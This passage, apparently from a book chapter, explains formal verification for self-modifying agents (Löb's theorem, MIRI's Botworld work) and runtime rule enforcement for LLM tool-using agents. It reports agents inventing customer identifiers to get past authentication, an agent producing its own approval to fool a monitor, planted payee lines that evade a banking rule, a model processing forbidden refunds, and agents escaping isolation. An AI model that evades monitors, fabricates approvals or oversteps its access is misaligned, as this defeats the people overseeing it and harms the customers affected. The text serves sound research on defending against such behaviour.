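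### Machines that are built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no verifier can work for every AI system. Their example is a system that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. They propose starting with a finite set of components with proven properties and combining them only by operations that preserve those properties. This yields infinitely many systems that need no further testing.

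Melo and colleagues also require the system to always halt. An ordinary neural network does so because it performs a fixed number of calculations. If its input has L bits, a verifier could in principle try all 2^L inputs, but even for a small image this would take longer than the age of the universe. They therefore prefer a filter. A "judge" function J(i, o) determines whether output o is acceptable for input i. If it isn't, the system returns a substitute that the judge is known to accept. The filter works for any system that halts.

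The filter is a form of runtime enforcement, so like a shield it needs an acceptable substitute in every situation. The judge can ensure there is one only if it has a model of the environment. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already defined the judge, and concede that defining it is the main difficulty in practice.

They also point out that the guarantee can fail when a language model runs in a loop as an agent. Each call to the model halts, but the loop may not, and a judge that examines one output at a time doesn't cover the whole sequence. One of their remedies is a counter that forces the system to stop after a fixed number of steps. Another is a utility function that subtracts a growing cost for time:

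U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and after some time the cost C(t) exceeds any possible reward. The counter stops the agent whatever it is trying to do, whereas the cost only gives the agent a reason to stop, so it works only if the agent maximises U. Relying on the cost therefore assumes an answer to the question Melo and colleagues want to make decidable, which is whether an AI system pursues the objective its designers specified.

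Halting is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful proof. Klein and colleagues verified the seL4 kernel, which runs for as long as the computer is on. A program may halt after sending one command to a valve while the water in the tank continues to rise, so whether the command was safe depends on what happens in the tank.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their article restates established theorems, and that guaranteeing that a system halts makes its alignment decidable but doesn't ensure it. Their argument and CSER's refute the claim that undecidability rules out all proofs of safety. Neither argument shows that a system built under these restrictions could do everything people want from a superintelligence, and Alfonseca and colleagues don't show that it couldn't.

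The restrictions are hardest to maintain for an agent that writes and runs its own programs, because its designers can't inspect those programs in advance. The agent could limit itself to programs for which it has found a proof, but it would then have to give up any useful program whose proof it couldn't find. If the new program is itself an agent that relies on proofs, Löb's theorem also limits how far the first agent can trust it.

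## Agents that build or modify other agents

An agent can check a program before running it, but if the program is an agent, its later choices will depend on situations that nobody can list in advance. The problem is worse when the new agent is more capable than the old one. A chess player can't predict every move of a much stronger opponent, because then she would be just as strong, but she can predict that the opponent will win. Similarly, an agent that builds a more capable successor, or rewrites itself into one, needs a general argument that whatever the successor chooses will be acceptable.

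Much of the theory comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself. They call the problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

### A suggester and a verifier

Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, describe an agent with two parts. The suggester is a sophisticated program that nobody has verified, while the verifier is simple and trustworthy. At each step:

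1. The suggester receives an observation and a default command. It returns a command of its own, with a proof that this command is no worse than the default.
2. The verifier checks the proof.
3. If the proof is valid, the agent carries out the suggested command. Otherwise it carries out the default.

This is a form of runtime enforcement, but unlike a shield, the verifier accepts any command that comes with a valid proof, including a command to build a new agent. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a simple verifier can control a very capable suggester. However, the proof guarantees only that a command is no worse than the default, which may itself be terrible, such as standing still in a burning building.

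*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. A simple rule is to accept an update only if it leaves the replacement mechanism and its proof checker unchanged and comes with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement. The designers then have to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true.

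A more general rule would also allow updates that change the replacement mechanism, as long as a proof shows that the whole new version is safe. The present version would then have to rely on proofs that the new version finds later, possibly using a different mechanism.

### Löb's theorem

A theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements. Let T be the theory in which the agent reasons, and suppose that it includes ordinary arithmetic. Logicians can encode proofs as numbers, so T can express the statement "T proves φ", written □φ. One might expect T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, since this only means that φ is true if it has a proof. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed otherwise:

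if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ

T can therefore prove that a proof of φ would be reliable only if it also proves φ itself. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Add ¬φ to T as an axiom and call the new theory U.
2. U proves ¬φ, so it also proves ¬□φ, which means that T does not prove φ.
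3. If T does not prove φ, adding ¬φ to T cannot cause a contradiction. U can carry out this reasoning too, so U proves that U is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, U is therefore inconsistent.
5. Since adding ¬φ to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, with similar goals. They call this tiling, because each agent builds the next and the pattern repeats. Suppose the first agent builds a successor only if T proves that all the successor's actions will be safe. The successor also reasons in T, and takes an action a only after it has found a proof that a is safe. The first agent can examine the successor's program, so it knows that

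successor takes a → □safe(a)

but it needs to prove that

successor takes a → safe(a)

The missing step is □safe(a) → safe(a), meaning that if T proves action a is safe, then a is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions it already proves safe. The first agent would therefore have to find a safety proof in advance for every action it can't rule out, which is the case-by-case check it was trying to avoid.

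If everything that T proves is true, all the successor's actions are safe, but the first agent cannot prove this in T. The designers cannot solve this by adding the missing step as an axiom for every action and giving the enlarged theory to both agents. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory would prove every action safe, including those that destroy the agent. Kumar (2016, *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar*) compares such problems to the liar paradox, "this sentence is false".

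### Trust that runs out

An agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₁ be a theory T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. Let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on up to T₁₀₀. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can prove that if T₉₉ proves an action safe, the action is safe, so it can approve a successor that uses T₉₉. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because T₁₀₀ and T₉₉ are different theories.

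The hundredth successor uses T₀ and cannot approve another agent like itself. If the agent replaces itself once a day, it reaches this point in just over three months. Each successor also reasons in a weaker theory than its predecessor, even though it was meant to be more capable.

Starting at a higher level allows a longer chain of successors, but not an endless one. Mathematicians can define a theory that includes all the numbered theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent that uses this theory can approve a successor at level one billion, but each successor after that must use a lower level than the one before. Even in the sequences of theories that Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied, which continue far beyond the numbered levels, every descending path ends after finitely many steps.

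### An unknown number of steps

Parametric polymorphism replaces the fixed level with an unknown number κ, so that every generation can use the same theory. In outline, this theory has an axiom that whatever it proves about κ is true of κ − 1, if κ is greater than zero. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep things safe for κ steps, and it hands over to a successor after one step. The successor proves that its own actions are safe for κ steps. The first agent can conclude only that they are safe for κ − 1 steps, but this is enough because the first agent's own action covers the other step.

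The disadvantage is that the agent never learns how large κ is. It cannot prove that things will stay safe for even one step, because a proof that κ is greater than zero would let the theory prove its own consistency. Designers must also be able to divide the agent's goal into steps, as they can with a goal such as avoiding an accident.

Fallenstein and Kumar use a related method called model polymorphism, which states the strength of the assumptions more openly. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v of the operating system, and all later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let L(t) be a mathematical assumption that becomes stronger as t increases. The system accepts a new version v only with a proof that

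for every t: L(t) → Safe(t, v)

By a theorem that Fallenstein and Kumar proved, the existence of such a proof implies that

for every t: L(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)

The conclusion needs a stronger assumption than the proof did, so it does not conflict with Löb's theorem. Now consider the initial version, v₀. It is safe for t + 1 updates if it behaves well until the first update and every version it accepts is then safe for t updates. Engineers prove the first condition directly, and the theorem gives the second under the assumption L(t + 1). It follows that

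for every t: L(t) → Safe(t, v₀)

The system requires exactly this statement about each new version. A new version can therefore use the same argument for its own successors, and the theory doesn't become weaker from one version to the next.

The proof requires assuming L(t), which asserts that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual constructions, such as forming the set of all subsets. The standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that even one exists. Proving safety for any number of updates requires L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this would follow if a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinite size, exists, as set theorists fairly often assume. The proof that a computer will never overwrite a file still depends, however, on an assumption about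 infinite sets that no experiment could test.

### Reflection inside a proof assistant

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains why Fallenstein and Kumar set out to implement the method. Few people had tried to describe a verification system inside itself, and researchers who worked only on the theory might misjudge which parts would be hard to engineer.

They used HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). Kumar and other colleagues had already written a complete description of HOL within HOL4. The researchers therefore had two copies of the logic, an outer one in which they prove theorems and an inner one that those theorems are about. They wanted to show that any statement provable in the inner logic is true in the outer logic.

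The earlier work had shown that whatever the inner logic proves is true in all its models, the mathematical structures that satisfy its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar built a model in which each term has the same meaning as in the outer logic. Any statement that the inner logic proves is true in this model, and therefore also true in the outer logic. To build the model, they assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is a stronger assumption than a model of HOL needs.

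About 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof automate the construction. For almost any statement a user enters, the program produces a theorem that the statement is true if the inner logic proves it. This works even for a false statement, in which case the theorem implies that the inner logic cannot prove it. By Löb's theorem, if HOL is consistent, it could not prove this for a false statement without the extra assumption.

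The exception to "almost any" caused the main difficulty. HOL allows statements that apply to many types of object at once, and the new model is built from objects of one type. To handle a statement about that type, the program would have to fit a copy of the whole type into a smaller part of it. A single cardinal therefore supports only one round of reflection. To repeat the process, Fallenstein and Kumar needed the increasing assumptions L(t).

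The reflection theorems, including the one for model polymorphism, were proved in HOL4. An operating system served only as an illustration, and the verification of an actual self-modifying system was left to future work.

### Botworld

For this project, the researchers chose Botworld, which MIRI presents as a toy environment for studying self-modifying agents. Botworld is a cellular automaton, a grid whose squares change step by step according to fixed rules. Its robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram other robots. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, recommended a grant of $36,750 for the project.

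Kumar and Fallenstein wanted to build a Botworld agent, with a suggester and a verifier, that could change itself into a provably safe agent of the same design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a certain robot is never destroyed. The agent would also be able to raise the minimum utility it required.

By January 2017, they had described Botworld formally in HOL and designed the agent. They had only part of the proof that the suggester-verifier design was correct, and their software for model polymorphism was unfinished. They reported two main difficulties:

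- An agent that improves its suggester should be able to run a program that it receives as data. A verified way of doing this was still a research topic, so they inserted the suggester's code into the agent's program instead.
- Every proof from the suggester has to include definitions of Botworld, of the agent's utility function and of the machinery for model polymorphism. The time their earlier software took grew faster than the number of definitions. They wrote an alternative that assumes as many definitions as possible instead of constructing them.

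They estimated that building a self-improving Botworld agent would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools it needed. One of those tools, a proof assistant with a verified implementation called Candle, was still in progress. The CakeML project has since released it (*The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*).

Botworld is an easy case in one respect, because its rules are fixed and known exactly. If an agent of this kind worked in a changing world and required every successor to prove itself safe in the original environment model, each generation could meet the requirement while the model became less and less accurate. The agent would need a way to revise the model and a standard for deciding which revisions to accept.

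Kumar and Fallenstein were cautious about program verification for AI in general. They called proofs "premature" because nobody had clear specifications for AI systems, but they thought a highly reliable system should eventually have a formal argument behind it. They saw only one area where formal methods could already help, reflective reasoning. They also suggested looking for designs that reduce a larger problem to the correctness of a program, as an argument about seL4's architecture had done for the system's security.

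### Systems that keep a fixed standard

People routinely verify programs despite Rice's theorem, and Löb's theorem may be just as avoidable in practice. Milawa, an existing theorem prover that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, can safely replace its entire proof checker once it has a proof that the old checker could also have proved everything the new one accepts. Milawa never has to show that provable statements are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the replacement. The new checker may find proofs faster, but it can't prove anything the old one couldn't.

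*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies a similar rule to an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules while running. A person, a language model or a search program may propose a change, but must supply a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that existing programs will still give the same results. In one example, the proposed change is that a number written in front of others multiplies them, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The interpreter accepts this because (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a proposal to double every numerical result because (+ 1 2) would then give 6.

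In Amin's system, even the rules for accepting changes can change, subject to a check one level higher. But Lean's proof checker stays fixed, so no version has to rely on a new standard of proof. Like Milawa's rule, this lets designers avoid the obstacle in practice if they can settle on one standard of proof permanently. Both systems prove only properties of components. An agent that acts in the world may need to change more than its programs, for example when it discovers that its model of the environment is wrong.

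### A model that has to fit inside the world

The formula A ∥ E ⊨ φ treats the agent and its environment as separate. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object that a real agent is part of its environment and that its models must fit inside the world they describe. MIRI had criticised Markov decision processes on the same grounds when it released Botworld.

A Botworld robot cannot hold a complete model of its world in memory. Suppose its memory has m bits, and describing everything else in the world takes another r bits. A complete description of the present state, including the robot's own memory, then takes m + r bits, which is more than the robot can store. It could compress the description in special cases, but not for every state the world might be in.

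Proofs about such a world are still possible. The rules of Botworld are short enough to write down, and an invariant can cover all possible states without listing them. An agent can also use a simplified model, as long as the model allows everything that could happen. But the real world contains the agent's own computations, its successors and other agents, which may be as complicated as the agent. A model loose enough to allow for all of them may make almost every action look dangerous, and the agent would then reject most successors, including good ones.

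Embedded agents can also be altered from outside. In an MDP, no event can change the policy, but in Botworld another robot can reprogram the verifier, and a proof about the original verifier then no longer applies. Designers would therefore have to prove that the agent prevents other robots from tampering with it. This is a closed-loop property of the whole world and is much harder to prove than the correctness of a small proof checker.

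### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, since such an agent can consider it very probable that its successor's proofs are reliable. Armstrong did not show that these agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

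Logical induction, which Garrabrant and other researchers at MIRI published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as a computation proceeds. It has a form of self-trust. Conditional on its later giving a statement a probability of at least 90%, its present probability for that statement is also at least about 90%. But this holds only in the limit, and the theory gives no useful bound on how long an agent would have to wait. Kumar and Fallenstein listed support for logical induction among the improvements they wanted to make to the suggester-verifier design.

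Whether probabilistic trust is enough depends on where the doubt comes from. If an agent has a 0.1% doubt about the theory that all its successors share, the total risk from that doubt stays at 0.1% however many successors there are. But if each successor has an independent 0.1% chance of a dangerous flaw, the risk adds up as it did for the delivery robot's shortcut, and reaches 63% after 1,000 successors. To keep the total risk over a million successors below 0.1%, the chance of a flaw in each would have to be about one in a billion. No practical amount of testing could confirm a rate that low, so a long chain of successors would still need proofs, or some way to detect and repair a flawed successor before it builds the next one.

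## Language-model agents whose tool calls are checked against rules

Kumar and Fallenstein designed their self-improving agent for a toy world with fixed, known rules. Agents built on large language models already work in customer service, software engineering and healthcare, where nobody can list everything that might happen. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in such agents.

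A language model produces text, so developers let it act by giving it a list of tools, such as programs that look up an order or send an email. When the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments in a fixed format, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another tool call or a reply to the user.

Nobody has verified the model itself, partly because of its size. Qwen3-32B, one of the smaller language models in current tests, has 32 billion parameters, over 200 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. Another obstacle is that researchers have no exact definition of "an email that contains a trick" comparable to the one they used for "an intruder directly ahead" with the collision avoidance networks. The missing definition matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an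 instruction in an email or web page and the model follows it when it reads the text.

Researchers therefore check the sequence of tool calls. Each call has a name and definite arguments, so researchers can precisely state a rule such as "authenticate the customer before reading an order" and enforce it while the agent runs. As with Pek's car, the program that proposes the actions does not need to be verified.

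### A rule about reading orders

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system of this kind called Agent-C. One of their examples is an online shop whose agent must identify a customer before it does anything else. Slightly simplified, the rule for reading orders is

`before(get_order_details(order), True, f: find_user_id_by_email(any email), output(f) ≠ "Error: user not found" ∧ owner(order) = output(f) ∧ exists(order))`

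Before the agent reads an order, it must have successfully looked up a customer by email, the order must exist, and that customer must own it. "True" means that the rule applies to every order. Agent-C gets the owner from the shop's database through read-only functions that the tool developers supply.

The language has four other basic forms. "After" requires a later call, for example to close each file the agent has opened. "Seq" requires two calls in a given order, and "Exists" requires a certain call at least once. "Forall" restricts every call to a tool, for example by forbidding it to delete a particular folder.

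Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which can make statements about all or some objects of a kind. Here the objects are positions in the sequence of calls. With only the condition about the owner, the rule becomes

for every t: tool(t) = get_order_details → there is a t′ < t with tool(t′) = find_user_id_by_email ∧ output(t′) = owner(order(t))

### One call through Agent-C

In one test, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera and gives her order number. Kamath and colleagues first tried an agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether another model is following a policy written in English. The agent read the order at once and disclosed its details to a customer it had not identified. Agent-C deals with the same call as follows:

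1. The model writes the tool name get_order_details and then the order number. Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Agent-C queries the database to find out whether the order exists and who owns it.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls, which is still empty, and combines this record with the translated rules in one formula.
4. It passes the formula to Z3, a solver that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. The rule requires an earlier lookup, but there is no earlier call, so nothing can make the formula true.
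5. Agent-C discards the text back to the start of the tool name, and the model generates a new call, with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely.
6. Once the agent has looked up Sofia's email address and found that she owns the order, the original call passes the check.

Steps 1 and 5 require access to the model's probabilities for each next piece of text, which companies with closed models don't provide. For those models, Agent-C waits for a complete call, checks it, and prompts the model again if the call fails the check. If no attempt passes within a set limit, Agent-C replaces the call with one that only records an error message, which the model then receives. Doing nothing is usually an acceptable substitute for a forbidden action in a shop, but a car in the middle of a junction needs a fail-safe trajectory.

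Agent-C rejects a call only if no continuation could satisfy all the rules. For example, the agent can open a file that a rule requires it to close, because a later call can close it. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds a marker that rules out further calls and has the solver check the formula again.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules and Agent-C releases another call, the longer record also complies. Every session that ends normally therefore satisfies all the rules. A session can also end in an error state with a required call still missing, which the theorem doesn't cover. An "after" rule also can't refer to the result of the later call, so the agent satisfies the rule about files by calling the tool that closes a file, even if the tool fails and the file stays open.

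If Z3 runs out of time before it decides a formula, Agent-C rejects the call. This may block a harmless call, but it lets no violation through.

### Results in two simulated businesses

The team tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. There were 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. Utility is the share in which it broke no rule and also completed the task:

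| Model and business | Conformance, no checks | Conformance, Agent-C | Utility, no checks | Utility, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
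| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The theorem predicts the 100%, so these figures mainly test whether the team implemented Agent-C correctly. The effect on utility is more informative, because blocking calls could easily have stopped agents from finishing their work. However, an unchecked agent gets no credit for a task it completes by breaking a rule, so part of the gain may come from agents completing the same tasks without breaking rules rather than completing more tasks.

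The team also wrote 17 tasks for each business in which the customer wants something forbidden. In one scenario, a customer demands a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to process the refund, although its instructions prohibited this. It carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the shop's adversarial tasks when its calls weren't checked, while no model did so in any of them with Agent-C.

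These results cover only the written rules. Without the refund rule, Agent-C would have permitted the PayPal refund and still scored 100% conformance. The rules also don't cover the agent's replies to the customer, so it could promise a refund it isn't allowed to make. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke no rules but still failed more than half of the airline tasks.

Qwen3-32B took 44% longer per ordinary task with Agent-C than without it, averaging 480 seconds instead of 333. Access to the model's probabilities reduces this overhead. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, restarting each rejected call from scratch produced about two-thirds more output on the shop tasks than going back to the tool name, and lowered utility from 42.1% to 36.5%.

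### AgentSpec and VeriGuard

AgentSpec, another rule language for agents, attaches each rule to a trigger, such as an attempt to delete a file. If the rule's conditions hold when the trigger occurs, the system carries out a fixed response, such as blocking the action. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by simulated robots, and each rule took milliseconds to evaluate.

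In the Agent-C team's tests with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec reached 84.1% conformance in the shop and 79.3% at the airline, where it failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights. Its utility was 37.4% in the shop, well below Agent-C's, and 38.7% at the airline, slightly above Agent-C's. The Agent-C team also wrote the AgentSpec rules, and AgentSpec's own developers might have got better results.

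VeriGuard, from Google, does most of its verification before the agent starts. It generates a policy as a program, verifies it against formal requirements, and then uses it to filter the agent's actions. Dantas and colleagues consider it the closest, among the systems they reviewed, to a complete guarantee for agents that plan as they go. However, developers must be able to write a finite policy in advance, and VeriGuard can't cover situations that the policy leaves out.

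### When blocking stops the work

Agent-C's gains in utility contrast with the results of *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026). Sah also used the shop and the airline from τ-bench, with two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. One version of the agent called tools freely, another added planning, and a third also checked actions against the policy. The checks stopped up to 94% of the forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

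After a blocked action, the agents seldom found a permitted way to continue. GPT-OSS-20B recovered in 21% of cases on simpler tasks, and the rate was close to zero in complicated shop tasks. According to Sah, agents completed many tasks unsafely, mainly because they invented customer identifiers to get past authentication. Dantas and colleagues describe agents that tried one invention after another as the monitor blocked each one.

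If a checker misses some violations, repeated attempts also make it more likely that one gets through, because the risks add up as they did on the delivery robot's shortcut. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting through, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of ten succeeded. A real agent's attempts are not independent, but such a checker may still let many unsafe tasks through if the agent keeps trying.

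Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents may recover so badly because the model has probably seen few refused calls in training, which makes its choices after a refusal less reliable. In an unfamiliar situation, the number of mistakes can grow with the square of a task's length, so doubling the length could quadruple the mistakes. They present this as a hypothesis, and none of the studies tested it.

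The loss is avoidable. With Agent-C, Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of the shop tasks without breaking a rule, although it is smaller than both models Sah tested. When Agent-C rejects a call, it immediately has the model generate another. It also compares the customer who was looked up with the owner of the order, so inventing an identifier doesn't help. The two studies used different models, rules and software, so comparing them doesn't show how much each of these Agent-C features contributes.

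Dantas and colleagues grade the evidence for nine main claims in the field and give seven of them the lowest rating, "Very Low". The seven include perfect conformance through runtime enforcement and the low rate of safe completion after blocking. The rating means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. It applies to claims about how useful a checked agent will be, but not to Agent-C's theorem, which doesn't depend on experiments. One person chose the studies for their review, and a later check found ten eligible ones that the original search had missed.

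### From English to formal rules

Businesses write their policies in English, and few employees can translate them into logic. Language models can do it quickly, but they can produce a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. Suppose a model translates the shop's policy as "before reading an order, look up a customer" and omits the condition that the customer must own the order. A customer can then identify herself truthfully and ask for someone else's order. The solver correctly proves that the call satisfies the formula and approves it, even though the call violates the shop's policy.

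Planetarium, a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, tests how well models translate English descriptions into PDDL, a language for planning problems. GPT-4o wrote grammatical PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model with special training got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. The benchmark also involves translating whole planning problems, which may be harder than translating single safety rules.

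In a more encouraging test, Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy into Agent-C rules. The generated rules contained some unnecessary checks, but Qwen3-8B achieved the same conformance and utility with them as with the handwritten rules on 115 tasks. The two sets of rules could still differ in situations that the tasks didn't cover.

Some translation programs prompt the user to clarify ambiguous requirements, and others break long requirements into simpler parts. Dantas and colleagues report that both methods reduce errors of meaning, but they found no study with an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks.

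### A monitor tested on recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined how many real attacks general rules would catch. They checked published records of earlier experiments, without running any agents themselves. For this they used MonPoly, a program that monitors rules written in a temporal logic with time limits and variables for data. One collection of records, AgentDojo, contains prompt injections against agents that handle banking, travel, messages and office work. Another, STAC, has 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step.

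Their five general rules require approval before an agent deletes something, disables a protection, moves money, sends information out, or changes a device or setting. For instance, with "earlier" for "at some previous moment":

for every action a: G (destructive(a) → earlier approved(a))

The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the STAC chains. They also flagged 29.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs, which is too many for a system that blocks actions automatically. The user in AgentDojo gives only one instruction, at the start, so the records contain no approvals, and the rule about payments flags every payment, including those the user ordered.

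A rule about the recipient can separate attacks from ordinary work better. In two of the banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, retrieves past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run the payee is a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the attack, the account number appears only in an injected email. Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote one rule that flags only transfers to payees without an earlier record, and a similar rule for emails:

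| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work: sending anything out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The figures for harmless runs come from only 25 banking and 46 office runs, but the reduction was statistically clear when the researchers pooled the records of all the models in AgentDojo.

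The monitor missed attacks whose harm was in the text of a message, because it checks which tools an agent uses and not what the agent writes. It also missed 136 STAC chains whose last action, such as changing a calendar or a spam filter, belonged to none of the five classes. On a third collection, R-Judge, where much of the harm is bad advice or disclosed secrets, the general rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones.

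In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule was violated before the final harmful call, so a live monitor could have intervened in time. In another 17.7%, the first violation was the harmful call itself, which a live monitor would have to block before it ran. Kekatos and colleagues didn't test what an agent would do after a call was blocked, and Sah's results suggest that some agents would keep trying.

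### What the logs must record

A monitor can apply a rule only if the record contains the facts the rule depends on. One rule in the study permits an agent to export data if it received consent within the past 24 hours. In an artificial log, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. Nobody could test this rule on the three collections, because they preserve the order of calls but not their times.

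Kekatos and colleagues propose that every entry in a log should have twelve fields:

- the time, the session, and who acted
- the tool, the action, and the object and recipient of the action
- where the information came from, and whether that source is trusted
- an identifier for any approval
- the state of the system before and after the action

Extra fields won't help if the user never has a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where the policy requires confirmation before a change, the user explicitly gives permission before the agent changes something in 52.5% of recorded conversations. Only 0.6% of the STAC chains contain an approval before the harmful step.

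### Who decides what counts as approved

A solver can check a rule about confidential documents, but it can't determine which documents are confidential. Consider the rule

for every document d and recipient r: G (send(d, r) ∧ confidential(d) → employee(r))

A person or a program has to decide when "confidential" applies. If a classifier misses one confidential document in twenty, the agent can send those documents to anyone without breaking the rule. It can also copy a paragraph from a confidential report into a new, unlabeled file. Researchers call the link between a symbol and what it stands for "grounding". The cruise control's belief that the distance was safe raised the same problem, because the proof held whether or not the belief was true.

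Some symbols have a reliable source. In Agent-C's rule for reading orders, the shop's database determines who owns an order. The customer's identity is less certain, since anyone who knows a customer's email address and order number can pass the check. For actions that need the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records the customer's approval. The language model decides when to call this tool. If it misreads a hesitant answer as a yes, the tool records an approval the customer never gave, and the rule is still satisfied.

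In one of the STAC chains, the agent produces its own approval. It searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deletes data. Kekatos and colleagues had their program treat any tool with "confirm" in its name as an approval, so the monitor raised no alert. An early version also searched names for "ack", short for "acknowledge", so it counted unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack as approvals. After the team corrected this error, the program still classified only 47 of 54 tool names exactly as a person had.

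An attacker can exploit such weaknesses. The banking rule counts a payee as known if the account number appeared earlier in a sender or recipient field. In each run that the rule had flagged, Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in the same format with the attacker's account number. The monitor then treated the attacker as a known payee in 94% of these runs. The equivalent attack on the email rule succeeded in 99%.

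A revised rule removed this weakness by accepting an account number only if it came in reply to a lookup the agent itself had made. None of the planted lines worked against the new rule, and the monitor caught as many of the original attacks as before. The rule still depends on the tool that answers the lookup, so an attacker who controls that tool can make any payee look familiar.

Four monitors, including one with a machine-checked proof that its algorithm is correct, gave identical results on STAC. Better proofs about the monitor would therefore not have prevented any of these grounding errors.

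### Tools that change after the rule is written

Agent-C's proof assumes a fixed list of tools. Suppose a shop adds a search function that also displays order details, and nobody updates the rules. An agent can then read orders without identifying the customer, and conformance stays at 100%, because the rule requiring identification applies only to get_order_details. Developers can avoid this by blocking every tool that has no rule, but then agents can't use a new tool until someone writes a rule for it.

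Small changes to existing tools can also stop a rule from working. The shop's rule compares the result of a lookup with the text "Error: user not found". If the shop changes this message to "No such customer", a failed lookup passes that comparison. This does no harm here, because the new message doesn't match the owner of any order, so the second condition still fails. A rule with only the first condition would have stopped working without warning. Websites are harder to cover with rules, because their owners can change what a button does without telling the agent's developers.

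Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the data that the tools use. If an employee changes an order's payment method after Agent-C has checked it but before the refund goes out, the refund may go to the wrong account. Remote Agent's deadlock arose in a similar way, when an event occurred between a check and the step that relied on it. The shop could prevent the refund error by locking the order until the refund is complete.

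Verification also assumes limits on what the agent can reach. In several incidents in 2026, agents reached outside systems when their developers believed they were isolated, so any guarantee based on that isolation would have failed.

### Permitted steps and whole plans

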